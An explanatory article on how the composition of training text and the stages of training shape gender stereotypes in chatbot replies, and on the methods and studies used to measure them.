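# How training data composition drives gender stereotypes in chatbot responses

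## How a chatbot is trained and what counts as a gender stereotype

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies with a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, its training corpus. Women and men do not contribute equally to that text, and writers describe them in different terms, so some of these differences very likely reach the replies. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an unfinished version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had the user's first name on file. Two requests asked "What is 44:4" and differed only in that name, and the model answered both incorrectly. Its reply to Melissa said that 44:4 is the ratio of adults to infants, while its reply to Anthony said that it is the ratio of chromosomes to crossovers in genetic algorithms, a computing technique.

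After a further stage of training, GPT-4o-mini told both users that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. The replies about infants for the woman and computing for the man fit a familiar pattern, but Eloundou and colleagues warn against concluding much from one pair of replies, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In another of their examples, users asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE". It sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the balance shifted with the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared. A stereotype in a chatbot is therefore a tendency across many replies, and explaining it means finding where in the chatbot's development that tendency arose.

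### From next-word prediction to an assistant

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The chatbot software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. The algorithm minimizes the average of −log P(next token | text so far). This average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If "she" followed "the nurse said that" nine times in ten in that text, the best prediction would give "she" a probability of 0.9.

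This objective does not distinguish between a rule of grammar, a fact about nurses and a prejudice. Hafner (2025) illustrates this in *Do language models have an issue with gender?* with sentences that begin "women are". In a corpus, such sentences may come from a feminist blog, a health website or a men's-rights forum, and a model trained on enough text from men's-rights forums will rate a sexist continuation as likely.

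Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from general text. Commercial developers rarely release their corpora, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions of a whole model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its pretraining mix contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, with roughly three quarters from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. Wikipedia, which much research into bias relies on, supplies 0.04%.

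The web portion is heavily filtered and reweighted. The team dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, kept only pages with English text and removed duplicates. It then gave extra weight to science and software, and repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times. The team chose these proportions by testing small models on benchmarks. A larger share of software text presumably also changes the mix of people who wrote the corpus, whether or not the team intended it.

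A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with more mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, including quiz questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from Reddit threads. The team deliberately held back question-and-answer text until this stage. This produces the base model, which continues documents and has had no dedicated training as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how it can still act like one. An operator formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's lines. In this account, the model is simulating a character, much as it would continue the speech of someone in a novel, and later training refines that character.

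That later training is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-word prediction on example requests with good answers. The instruction-tuning set for Olmo 3's standard chat model holds about 2.15 million prompts, including about 302,000 from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and about a million mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. Many of the answers were generated by AI models. For instance, the team replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from the newer GPT-4.1, so patterns that GPT-4.1 learned from its undisclosed corpus could pass into Olmo 3.

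Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO) for this stage. For many pairs, the team took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a small model of the same family. The label in those pairs depends only on model size, so if the two models also write differently about women and men, training rewards that difference too. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that score well. Developers often base the scores on human feedback, but Olmo 3 relies heavily on tasks that a program can check.

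Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline or redirect certain requests, takes place during these stages. Prompts from three safety collections make up about 5% of Olmo 3's instruction set and 10% of its preference set. Refusal training can lead a model to decline some questions about gender altogether. Hafner says that early language models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes and that modern ones decline to answer, but she argues that the associations remain in the models.

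After training ends, an operator can still shape the replies with instructions that the user never sees, usually called a system prompt. These can set a persona, a character with a name, a gender, a job or a manner of speaking. The model then predicts what such a character would write next, with its parameters unchanged. Marks and colleagues describe an early version of the technique, which placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's first message. Stored facts about the user, such as the name "Melissa", can reach the model in a similar way.

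Older chatbots had far fewer layers. Some ran on hand-written rules, so a stereotype in their replies came from whoever wrote the rule. Others learned mostly from dialogue. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) examined the usual sources of the time: Twitter, Reddit's political discussions, film scripts and technical support chats. The paper also mentions Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after it posted racial slurs like those in its training text.

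Even with a design this simple, a chatbot's replies depend on how the software chooses words as well as on the training text. Henderson and colleagues trained a dialogue model on the Twitter data, 3.63% of which a classifier flagged as offensive. With the same data and type of model, the classifier flagged 4.06% of replies when the software drew words at random according to their probabilities, and 0.21% when it searched for the most probable reply.

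### Four senses of gender composition

A corpus can be skewed by gender in several senses. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. A slightly different division into four is useful for tracing a chatbot's replies to its training data.

Composition can refer to who wrote the text. The Yelp reviews that Dinan and colleagues used are balanced by author, with about a million examples each from men and women. In film subtitles, male characters have about twice as many lines as female ones, but this doesn't show the writers' gender, because someone else wrote the characters' lines.

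The composition of training data also includes who is mentioned in it. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues searched Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo model, for 220 occupations. Only 28 of them appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

To compare how writers describe women and men, Dinan and colleagues listed the words most over-represented in Wikipedia biographies of each gender. The women's list includes "blonde", "sexy", "pregnant" and "romantically", and the men's includes "presiding" and "oversee". These lists need careful reading, since "towed", "steamed" and "aground" also appear on the women's list, presumably because English speakers call ships "she".

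The last sense of composition is which kinds of exchange the text contains or lacks. Olmo 3's blocklist removes known adult sites before pretraining, along with any sexual conversations on them, including any in which someone says no. The safety collections later add very different requests, with model answers. These two decisions may affect how a chatbot handles a sexual message more than how often each pronoun appears in the text.

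A corpus can be gender-balanced in one respect and unbalanced in another. Adding a million biographies of women would change who is mentioned but might not change which adjectives describe women. Swapping "he" and "she" throughout would change who appears in the text but not who wrote it.

### What makes a reply stereotyped

The United Nations definition, reproduced in the Luxembourg government's *Stereotypes* glossary entry, describes a gender stereotype as a general view about the attributes or roles that women and men have or ought to have. UN Women's *Gender stereotypes* entry lists typical examples, such as men being competitive and independent and women being cooperative and nurturing. EIGE, the European Union's agency for gender equality, defines stereotyping as ascribing traits or roles to an individual solely because she is a woman or he is a man.

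A chatbot gives a stereotyped reply when it states such a view or treats a person according to it when gender is the only evidence. This definition applies whether or not a chatbot believes anything. It excludes claims about a group that ascribe no trait, such as "Women are underrepresented in leadership", which reports a fact about jobs. Eloundou and colleagues likewise distinguish harmful stereotypes from differences in general, such as a chatbot giving a story a heroine when the user has a woman's name.

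The simplest form of gender stereotyping is assuming a gender that nobody has stated. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, showed ten recent models short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" or the same sentence about a Superman figure. They asked each model to imagine the writer: "I need a name, an age and a gender." Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, named a boy for every masculine phrase in every run but followed the stereotype noticeably less consistently for feminine phrases. Mistral Small 4 departed from the stereotype more often for masculine phrases. Half of the models showed no significant difference between masculine and feminine phrases. All ten presumably learned from a lot of similar web text, so their differences are a first hint that this text is only part of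 the explanation.

A model may also describe women and men differently. In GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, Jacqueline Rowe of the University of Edinburgh reports a test of 24 models in 30 languages. The test used pairs of sentences that differ only in the speaker's gender, such as "I vacuumed the entire house" followed by "she said" or "he said". The models linked women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. Some stereotypes did not appear, including the idea that women are weak. The test measured associations inside the models rather than what chatbots write to users.

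The consequences are easiest to see in the advice chatbots give. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), researchers asked chatbots for salary recommendations and changed only the gender cue. Stating that the person was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. When a first name was the only cue, the gap ranged from $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. The user's own language style may be enough to change the reply. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reported a Johns Hopkins study in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. Chatbots can also treat men worse. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) found that models given matched accounts of conflicts replied more punitively when the person at the center was a man and used more therapeutic wording when she was a woman.

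Finally, a chatbot can act out a stereotype without stating one. Suppose its hidden instructions name it Emma and make it a cheerful secretary, and it apologizes when a user insults it and responds to a sexual remark with coy thanks. These replies make no claims about women, but they pair a female persona with a submissive or flirtatious manner. One could detect the stereotype by renaming the persona Edward, sending the same messages and comparing the replies. If Marks and colleagues are right, the model builds Emma out of characters in its pretraining text, which would make fictional secretaries a plausible source. However, they are unsure how fully their theory explains chatbot behavior.

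### Tracing a reply back to the data

To trace any of these forms to the data, researchers need to establish which feature of the text produces the stereotype, at which stage of training that feature enters, and whether the reply would change if the feature did. Attributing the stereotype to the corpus as a whole is too broad to be useful, since in a loose sense everything a base model produces comes from its corpus. It has nothing else to learn from.

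One approach is to compare counts in the corpus with the model's output. Thaler and colleagues did this for the first Olmo base model and found that occupations with a higher share of women in Dolma tended to have a higher share in the generated text. Another is to give the model the same request after each stage of training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of Olmo 3 for stories about workers without specifying their gender. Each stage of post-training made a female character more likely, and by the end the odds were about three times those of the base model. Yet female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the instruction-tuning text, and most of the 15 occupations they examined appeared mainly with men. They concluded that the skew in the data was too small to explain the shift.

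That is good evidence that replies don't simply copy word counts, but the data could still contribute to the stereotypes. Counting gendered words measures who is mentioned, but not the other senses of composition. Ettinger and colleagues also started this instruction tuning from a model they had already tuned on separate reasoning examples, which could have had a skew of their own. To test whether the data is responsible, researchers would need to retrain the model on altered text and ask for the same stories again.

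## Measuring gender in training text and stereotypes in replies

Gadhia and colleagues found the 7.7% surplus of female words in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning text by counting words, the simplest way to measure gender in a corpus. Researchers count the words from a masculine list, such as "he", "father" and "king", and from a feminine list, then calculate each gender's share. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reports these shares for six collections of dialogue. The masculine share ranged from 50% in ConvAI2, where people chat as an assigned persona, to 73% in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game.

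A word count is easy to run and repeat, but its accuracy depends on its word lists. The list that Dinan and colleagues used lacks "hag" and "wench", both of which suit a medieval fantasy world. Lists built from standard pairs like "king" and "queen" probably omit insults more often than other words, so the count may miss women most often where the text is hostile to them. The masculine share also doesn't show how common gendered words are. In Wizard of Wikipedia, another of the six collections, 66% of the gendered words are masculine, but fewer than one word in a thousand is gendered. Finally, a count doesn't measure how the text describes people. The queen in LIGHT spends her days doing embroidery, but a queen who led an army would add the same amount to the count.

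### Co-occurrence and the choice of reference

To link gender to a particular job, researchers count co-occurrences. For each of their 220 occupations, Thaler and colleagues took a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma, split them into sentences and looked for gendered words near the job title. The co-occurrence score for an occupation and a gender is a sum over every text that mentions the occupation:

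C(occupation, gender) = total number of words for that gender in those texts

Suppose the sentences mentioning "engineer" contain 80 masculine and 20 feminine words, so the observed shares are 0.80 and 0.20. The next step is to compare these shares with reference shares using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets.

- Distance from an even split: ½ × (|0.80 − 0.50| + |0.20 − 0.50|) = 0.30
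- Distance from a workforce that is 85% male: ½ × (|0.80 − 0.85| + |0.20 − 0.15|) = 0.05

The same sentences look heavily stereotyped by one standard and nearly accurate by the other. The distance is also the same whichever gender is overrepresented, so 20 masculine and 80 feminine words would score 0.30 against an even split too.

The right reference depends on the question. Comparing the text with an even split shows whether it presents engineering as a man's job, while comparing it with workforce figures shows whether it exaggerates existing segregation. But a model that matched the workforce figures would still make 85% of its engineers men. These figures also vary between countries, and many traits have no equivalent figures. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models assign emotions to women and men, used a 50:50 reference partly because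 nobody knows the true distribution of emotions by gender.

Averages also need careful interpretation. Thaler and colleagues averaged the distance from an even gender split across all occupations and got 0.25 for Dolma. Healthcare support jobs scored only 0.01, meaning the text splits them almost evenly between women and men. But women hold most of these jobs in the United States, so the text underrepresents women there too.

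Researchers can also use the corpus as the reference. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, measured how strongly each word is associated with "she" and with "he". Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. A word's score is PMI(word, "she") − PMI(word, "he"), so a positive score means the word leans female. If "engineer" appeared near "he" 80 times and near "she" 20 times, and the whole corpus had the same four-to-one ratio, its score would be zero. The score therefore identifies jobs whose skew differs from that of the whole corpus, but it doesn't show the corpus's general surplus of men.

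None of these scores shows whom a gendered word refers to. "The nurse helped him find his coat and his keys" adds three masculine words to the count for "nurse", although the nurse may be a woman. Gadhia and colleagues instead used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to label the gender associated with each mention of their 15 occupations. This should avoid many such mistakes, but the classifier will make others.

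### Comparing the replies with the text

The same kind of count works on a model's output. Thaler and colleagues gave the Olmo models prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and collected 50 responses for each combination of prompt, occupation and sampling setting. They labeled a response male or female only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender, and they discarded the rest. For each occupation, they then calculated:

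amplification = female share in the output − female share in the training text

A positive value means that women appear more often in the output than in the text, which may or may not mean a stronger stereotype. If women are 20% of the engineers in the text and 10% in the output, the result is −0.10. If they are 80% of the nurses in the text and 90% in the output, the result is +0.10. The stereotype has grown in both cases, but the average is zero, the same as if the model had reproduced the proportions in its data. It is safer to read the result for each occupation separately, or to compare distances from an even split, which grow by 0.10 for both jobs.

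Thaler and colleagues applied the formula to co-occurrences within sentences in the training text, but to whole responses in the output, after discarding the mixed ones. If each response had three gendered words, and each word independently had an 80% chance of being masculine, about 51% of responses would be entirely masculine and 0.8% entirely feminine. Without the mixed responses, 98% of the remainder would count as male, even though the model had exactly reproduced the 80% in its data. Real responses usually follow one person and are far more consistent, so the effect is probably much smaller in practice, but the counting method could still produce a slight amplification.

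### Scoring stories for gender, sentiment and regard

Counting pronouns works badly for longer stories. Gadhia and colleagues asked for stories of up to 300 words. In 15.9% of the stories whose prompts stated the worker's gender, the model wrote in the first person and used no gendered pronouns. They therefore had another language model label each story "male", "female" or "none" from clues such as names and titles. They tested this method on the 9,600 stories whose prompts stated a gender. The label was right for 90.5%, "none" for 4.0% and the wrong gender for 5.5%.

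Such errors can distort results when they affect one gender more than the other. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) showed that systematic classifier errors can push a study's conclusion in any direction, and that even very accurate classifiers can produce false findings. Suppose half of a model's characters are women, and the classifier labels 10% of the women as men but only 2% of the men as women. The measured female share would be 46%, which would wrongly suggest a small bias toward men. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem, so researchers need the error rate for each gender.

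Other classifiers score how a story presents its character. Sentiment is the emotional tone of the text, which Gadhia and colleagues calculated by labeling each sentence positive or negative and averaging the labels. Tone is a poor guide to stereotypes because a cheerful sentence can still put someone in a degrading role. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced regard, a score for how favorably a text presents a person's social standing. One of their examples, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", has positive sentiment but negative regard. A sentence about a person known for kindness who died alone has the opposite pattern.

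To build the measure, Sheng and colleagues had language models complete phrases such as "The woman worked as", then replaced the words for the person with "XYZ" so that raters' views of women or men would not influence their ratings. Three people rated each of 360 sentences. Sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how respected a person was, but only at 0.70 in sentences about jobs, because people often describe low-status jobs in neutral words. Sentiment alone would therefore miss some occupational stereotypes.

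Sheng and colleagues trained their automatic regard classifier on only 212 sentences and tested it on 30, where it was right just under 80% of the time. A single extra mistake would have lowered that accuracy by more than three percentage points. Gadhia and colleagues used a later version, which may be better. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) compared automatic scores with human labels and found correlations of 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. These correlations are high enough for comparing averages over thousands of texts, but not for judging a single reply.

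Regard also depends on the topic of the prompt. In the same experiment, text from the language model GPT-2 showed more negative regard for men after prompts about respect and for women after prompts about jobs. A text can also score high on regard and still contain a stereotype. A story about a selfless nurse who never complains would probably score well, even though it fits the traditional picture of a caring woman.

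### Pronoun tests and paired prompts

Pronoun-resolution tests measure whether a stereotype leads a system to misread a sentence. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known of these tests, WinoBias, which has 3,160 sentences and uses 40 occupations. In the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming," the person screaming is presumably the patient, so "she" refers to the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" should not affect the answer. If a system links "he" to the farmer but "she" to the nurse, it has followed the stereotype.

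Half of the test consists of sentences like this one, which require some knowledge of the world. In the other half, grammar is enough, as in "The nurse called the farmer and thanked him", where "him" cannot refer to the nurse. Zhao and colleagues used US labor statistics to decide which pronoun fits the stereotype for each job. A system passes if, on both kinds of sentence, it is equally accurate whether the pronoun fits the stereotype or contradicts it. The best system of the time scored 76.0 with the stereotype and 49.4 against it on the sentences that require world knowledge, and 88.7 and 75.2 on those that require only grammar.

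Zhao and colleagues note that WinoBias can prove that a system is biased, but not that it is free of bias. Their results also depended heavily on the choice of sentences. When they swapped the genders in ordinary documents, the same system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. The stereotype mattered mainly when other clues were weak. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used sentence pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender and found that a system's bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

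A model may favor "he" for reasons unrelated to the occupation in a sentence. Belem and colleagues tested 28 models on sentences that, apart from the pronoun, had no words strongly linked to either gender. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence, and counted the model as neutral if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of the models favored the male version. Models also favored men in the WinoBias sentences that remained after the researchers removed those with strongly gendered words. To show that a model has a stereotype about engineers, a study therefore needs to compare engineers with other jobs, because the model may favor "he" everywhere.

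Paired prompts apply the same principle to whole replies. The researcher sends two requests that differ only in a name or a stated gender and compares the answers. Economists used this design in a well-known 2004 field experiment, sending employers fictitious job applications that differed in the applicant's name. Over enough repetitions, any difference in the replies must come from the name or stated gender. But a name can suggest race, age or religion as well as gender, so using many names is safer than using one.

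Eloundou and colleagues combined this method with an audit of real conversations. They took the first message from each stored ChatGPT chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because the user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply. They then used another language model to check whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. Since replies vary by chance, they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. If 6 pairs in 100 had nursing advice for Mary and medical advice for John, and 5 had the opposite, the net rate would be 1%.

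Real requests make the result much more relevant to users than artificial test sentences, but they can also dilute it because many leave no room for gender. The net rate was below 0.1% over random English requests and above 2% for one older model when users asked for a story. For this reason, Eloundou and colleagues also report results for 66 separate tasks, which cover about a third of requests. Women and men may also ask about different things in different styles, and the audit misses any effect of those differences because it only swaps the name on a fixed message. Such a test could not have produced the Johns Hopkins finding about language associated with women.

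### What human raters miss

Researchers usually check all these automatic scores against human judgment. In the ChatGPT audit, human raters agreed closely with the language model about gender stereotypes, though less so about racial ones. But people also miss stereotypes, especially familiar ones, and raters looking for offensive content can miss those that are politely worded. Dinan and colleagues asked three people to look for offensive content in each of LIGHT's character descriptions, and at least one person flagged just over 2% of them. The raters flagged none of the seven descriptions that the researchers chose as examples of gender bias. One described a wife whose husband "only seems to stay with me out of duty", and another described a mother who tends to eight children with "a happy smile".

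Raters can also assign a gender that the text doesn't state. In another task, Dinan and colleagues asked people to label each character's gender and to choose "neutral" if the description did not state one. They warn that some raters may have assumed a gender anyway, which would widen the measured gap between male and female characters.

Most of these methods also recognize only two genders, a limit that Thaler and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to their word lists. Such methods exclude nonbinary people and miss cases where a model avoids gender by writing "they". *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers both. For this test, 100 English speakers wrote 640 short texts, some with "he" or "she" and others with "they" or no pronoun, and two models were asked to rewrite them. The score is the share of rewrites that add or change a gender. The models changed the gender in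 fewer than 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she", but they often added one when the original had none. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned a social worker into a "nice lady".

### Why tests of the same model disagree

Different methods of measuring bias do not always agree. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system, predicts bias in systems that use them. The standard test of embeddings measures whether, for example, male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, built them into systems that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, and measured whether the systems' bias changed in the same direction. Across hundreds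 of trained models, they found no reliable relationship, and under most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.

Later studies suggest that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation with WinoBias rose to moderate or high, but there was still little or none for hate speech detection. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset. An association inside a model may therefore predict behavior on a closely related task, but it is weak evidence about anything else. The same caution applies to the Edinburgh test in 30 languages.

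Tests of behavior also give conflicting results. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten such tests on ten large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests detected gender bias related to occupations, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Agreement was 0.07, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0.12. Mistral Large, for example, scored highest on WinoBias and exactly zero on a hiring test.

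Even the direction of the bias depended on the format. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote freely about people or resolved pronouns, but most favored women when Guey and colleagues made them choose between equally qualified candidates. The scoring scale complicates the comparison because it gives positive points both for favoring men and for following a stereotype. A model that made every nurse a woman could earn a positive score while adding women to its stories. This may reconcile the free-text result with the large share of female characters that Gadhia and colleagues found.

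The tests may disagree because the ten models are too similar to rank. To check this, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models. Several tests then became more consistent between the two halves of their questions, but the tests still did not agree with each other. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things. Their study was limited by having only 12 to 40 questions per test and by using their own reconstructions of the original tests, and it could have missed a weak agreement. Still, it gives good reason to distrust any claim based on a single score that one chatbot is less sexist than another.

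Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models descriptions of people, such as a person with long hair, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction typical of tests. For most models, the total variation distance between the pronoun probabilities under two wordings averaged about 0.5, which means that about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually had the larger effect, and prompts that looked like bias tests made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published tests, the bias sometimes reversed.

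Gao and Kreiss also found that forced choices exaggerate such shifts. If the probability of "he" falls from 51% to 49% and that of "she" rises by the same amount, the model's preferred answer flips from one gender to the other, although almost nothing has changed inside the model. Text that discusses gender bias differs from other text, and a model that has learned both will continue them differently, so they see no need to assume that the models know they are being tested. A change between two stages of training is therefore convincing evidence of where stereotypes come from only if the prompts stay the same and the result holds for several wordings.

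### Asking a chatbot whether it is sexist

Asking a chatbot directly is the most obvious test for stereotypes and one of the least informative. Two of the ten tests that Guey and colleagues ran come close to this. In one, models compared groups of people, and the typical model answered that the groups were equal 98% of the time. In the other, models answered questions that the given facts could not settle, and they nearly always gave a neutral answer. Yet the same models followed stereotypes when they wrote about people or resolved pronouns. Guey and colleagues infer that training has mostly removed stereotyped answers to direct questions. A model can learn to answer such questions neutrally without any change in how it writes stories.

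The chatbot is also in a poor position to know, because it normally has no record of its replies to other users to compare. When someone asks "Are you sexist?", it generates a likely answer based on what its training text contains about AI and bias and on how post-training shaped its replies to such questions, so admitting bias is no better evidence than denying it. The word "sexist" also makes gender central to the conversation, the same change that shifted the pronouns in Gao and Kreiss's experiment.

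*Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (Arronte Alvarez and Fincham, 2026) tested whether three leading models could recognize stereotypes in finished conversations. The models read 1,727 artificial tutoring dialogues, covering several kinds of stereotype, and had to decide whether each contained a stereotype, the opposite of one or neither. They were right 50% to 55% of the time, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. When they were wrong, their average confidence was still between 83 and 94 out of 100, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for the rating. When the researchers asked them to reconsider, the models changed their answer in 0.1% of cases.

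## Who writes and who is described in the training text

Chatbots of the late 2010s learned to converse from collections of dialogue, and Dinan and colleagues counted the gendered words in six of them:

| Collection | Contents | Gendered words per 1,000 words | Masculine share of gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | Conversations in a fantasy game | 9.4 | 73.4% |
| Reddit | Online discussions | 13.2 | 69.8% |
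| Wizard of Wikipedia | Chats about Wikipedia topics | 0.8 | 65.9% |
| Daily Dialog | Everyday conversations | 10.2 | 59.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats about emotional experiences | 20.7 | 53.5% |
| ConvAI2 | Small talk between assigned personas | 12.8 | 50.1% |

Paid online workers wrote all of LIGHT. Each worker received a character, such as a farmer or a witch, with a short persona, and played that character in a written conversation with another worker. The game has 258 male characters, 159 female characters, and 1,460 whose gender the persona doesn't state. The personas refer to men nearly three times as often as to women, partly because many of the women's personas are about a man. For example, the persona of Farmer Bob's wife includes the line "I help Farmer Bob everyday on the farm," while Bob's includes "I love being close to the earth" and never mentions her.

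The personas also shape the conversations that a chatbot learns to imitate. One persona is a wife who cooks and cleans for her husband, and when she meets a merchant she talks only about her cleaning. The medieval setting probably encouraged this, but it isn't the whole explanation. When Dinan and colleagues later asked workers for strong, diverse characters without stereotypes, and offered a woman adventurer as an example, the workers still invented three times as many men as women.

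ConvAI2 has 1,109 female personas and 1,048 male ones, but these counts are weak evidence of how the personas describe women. A collection containing only a farmer and his wife would also be half female, even if it described her only in relation to him. For this reason, Dinan and colleagues did not think equalizing the number of references to women and men was enough.

Henderson and colleagues used a classifier to look for hostility in their four dialogue sources. It flagged 4.5% of the messages in Reddit's political discussions as offensive, 3.6% on Twitter, 2.3% of film dialogue and 0.1% of technical support chats. The classifier made some mistakes, such as labeling "killing" a process, the usual term for stopping a program, as hate speech. The audit also covered hostility of every kind, so it doesn't show how much was aimed at women. Still, the highest rate was more than 30 times the lowest.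 A chatbot trained only on support chats would have very few examples of insults, and therefore of people responding to them.

### Estimates of women's share of the writing

Web pages rarely come with reliable information about their authors' gender, so any figure for a large corpus involves guesswork. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, produced the best-known estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. They multiplied each source's share of the training mix by an estimate of the share that women wrote:

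0.60 × 19% + 0.22 × 31% + 0.16 × 50% + 0.03 × 9% ≈ 26.5%

The four terms stand for Common Crawl (a huge public archive of web pages), pages linked from popular Reddit posts, books, and Wikipedia. The weights add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

The Common Crawl figure matters most and has the weakest support. Kuntz and Silva started from C4, a cleaned-up portion of Common Crawl in which patents, Wikipedia and news sites are prominent. They averaged women's share of US patent owners (13%), Wikipedia editors (9%) and reporters worldwide (36%). But the 25 largest websites in C4 supply only about 1% of its text. The rest includes many blogs, which Kuntz and Silva expect would raise the female share. If women wrote 40% of the Common Crawl text, women's total share would be 39%, and if they wrote 10%, it would be 21%.

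The other terms have problems too. The 31% is women's share of Reddit users, who chose the links but mostly didn't write the linked pages. The 50% comes from recently published books, but OpenAI has not said which books it used, and women wrote only 18% of the books published in 1960. Even the Wikipedia figure, from a survey around 2011, counts editors, not the amount of text each one wrote.

Women probably wrote less than half of this text, since their share is well below half in patents, news and Wikipedia, but the evidence can't support a figure as exact as 26.5%. Kuntz and Silva largely agree, and they present their calculation partly to show how much corporate secrecy forces researchers to guess. Others repeat the conclusion with fewer reservations. For example, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, states that younger men produce a disproportionate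 amount of web text, and the 26.5% estimate is one of its two sources for that claim.

Books allow firmer estimates because they usually name their authors. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) examined a collection that overlaps heavily with Books3, a set of about 200,000 books that developers have used to train language models. More of the collection's authors were men than women, though the gap has narrowed in recent decades. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used a language model to infer the gender of Japanese authors from their names. The male share ranged from 92% in 1944 to 66% in 1998.

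More female authors would not necessarily mean more female characters. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016) analyzed 600,000 amateur stories from the website Wattpad, where 46% of the authors with a known gender were women. Men used 1.23 male pronouns for every female one, and women used 1.25. The author's gender seems to matter more in older literature. *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature* (2022) found fewer female than male characters in Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books. The gap shrank but did not disappear after accounting for the author's gender.

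### Who appears in the text, and in what terms

Counts of the people mentioned in a corpus are much more reliable than estimates of who wrote it, and nearly all of them show more mentions of men than of women. In the training data for Google's PaLM model, 30% of documents contained male pronouns and 14% contained female pronouns, according to figures quoted in *ROBBIE* (2023). *ROBBIE* also found more documents with "he" than with "she" in most of the public datasets it examined. The ratio reached 3.78 in text from Hacker News, a site popular with programmers.

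Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) paper reports that "he" is more common than "she", but that "female" appears in a larger share of documents than "male". Writers may state a person's gender more often when they consider it unusual, as in "female engineer". If so, a high count for "female" could reflect the stereotype rather than counteract it.

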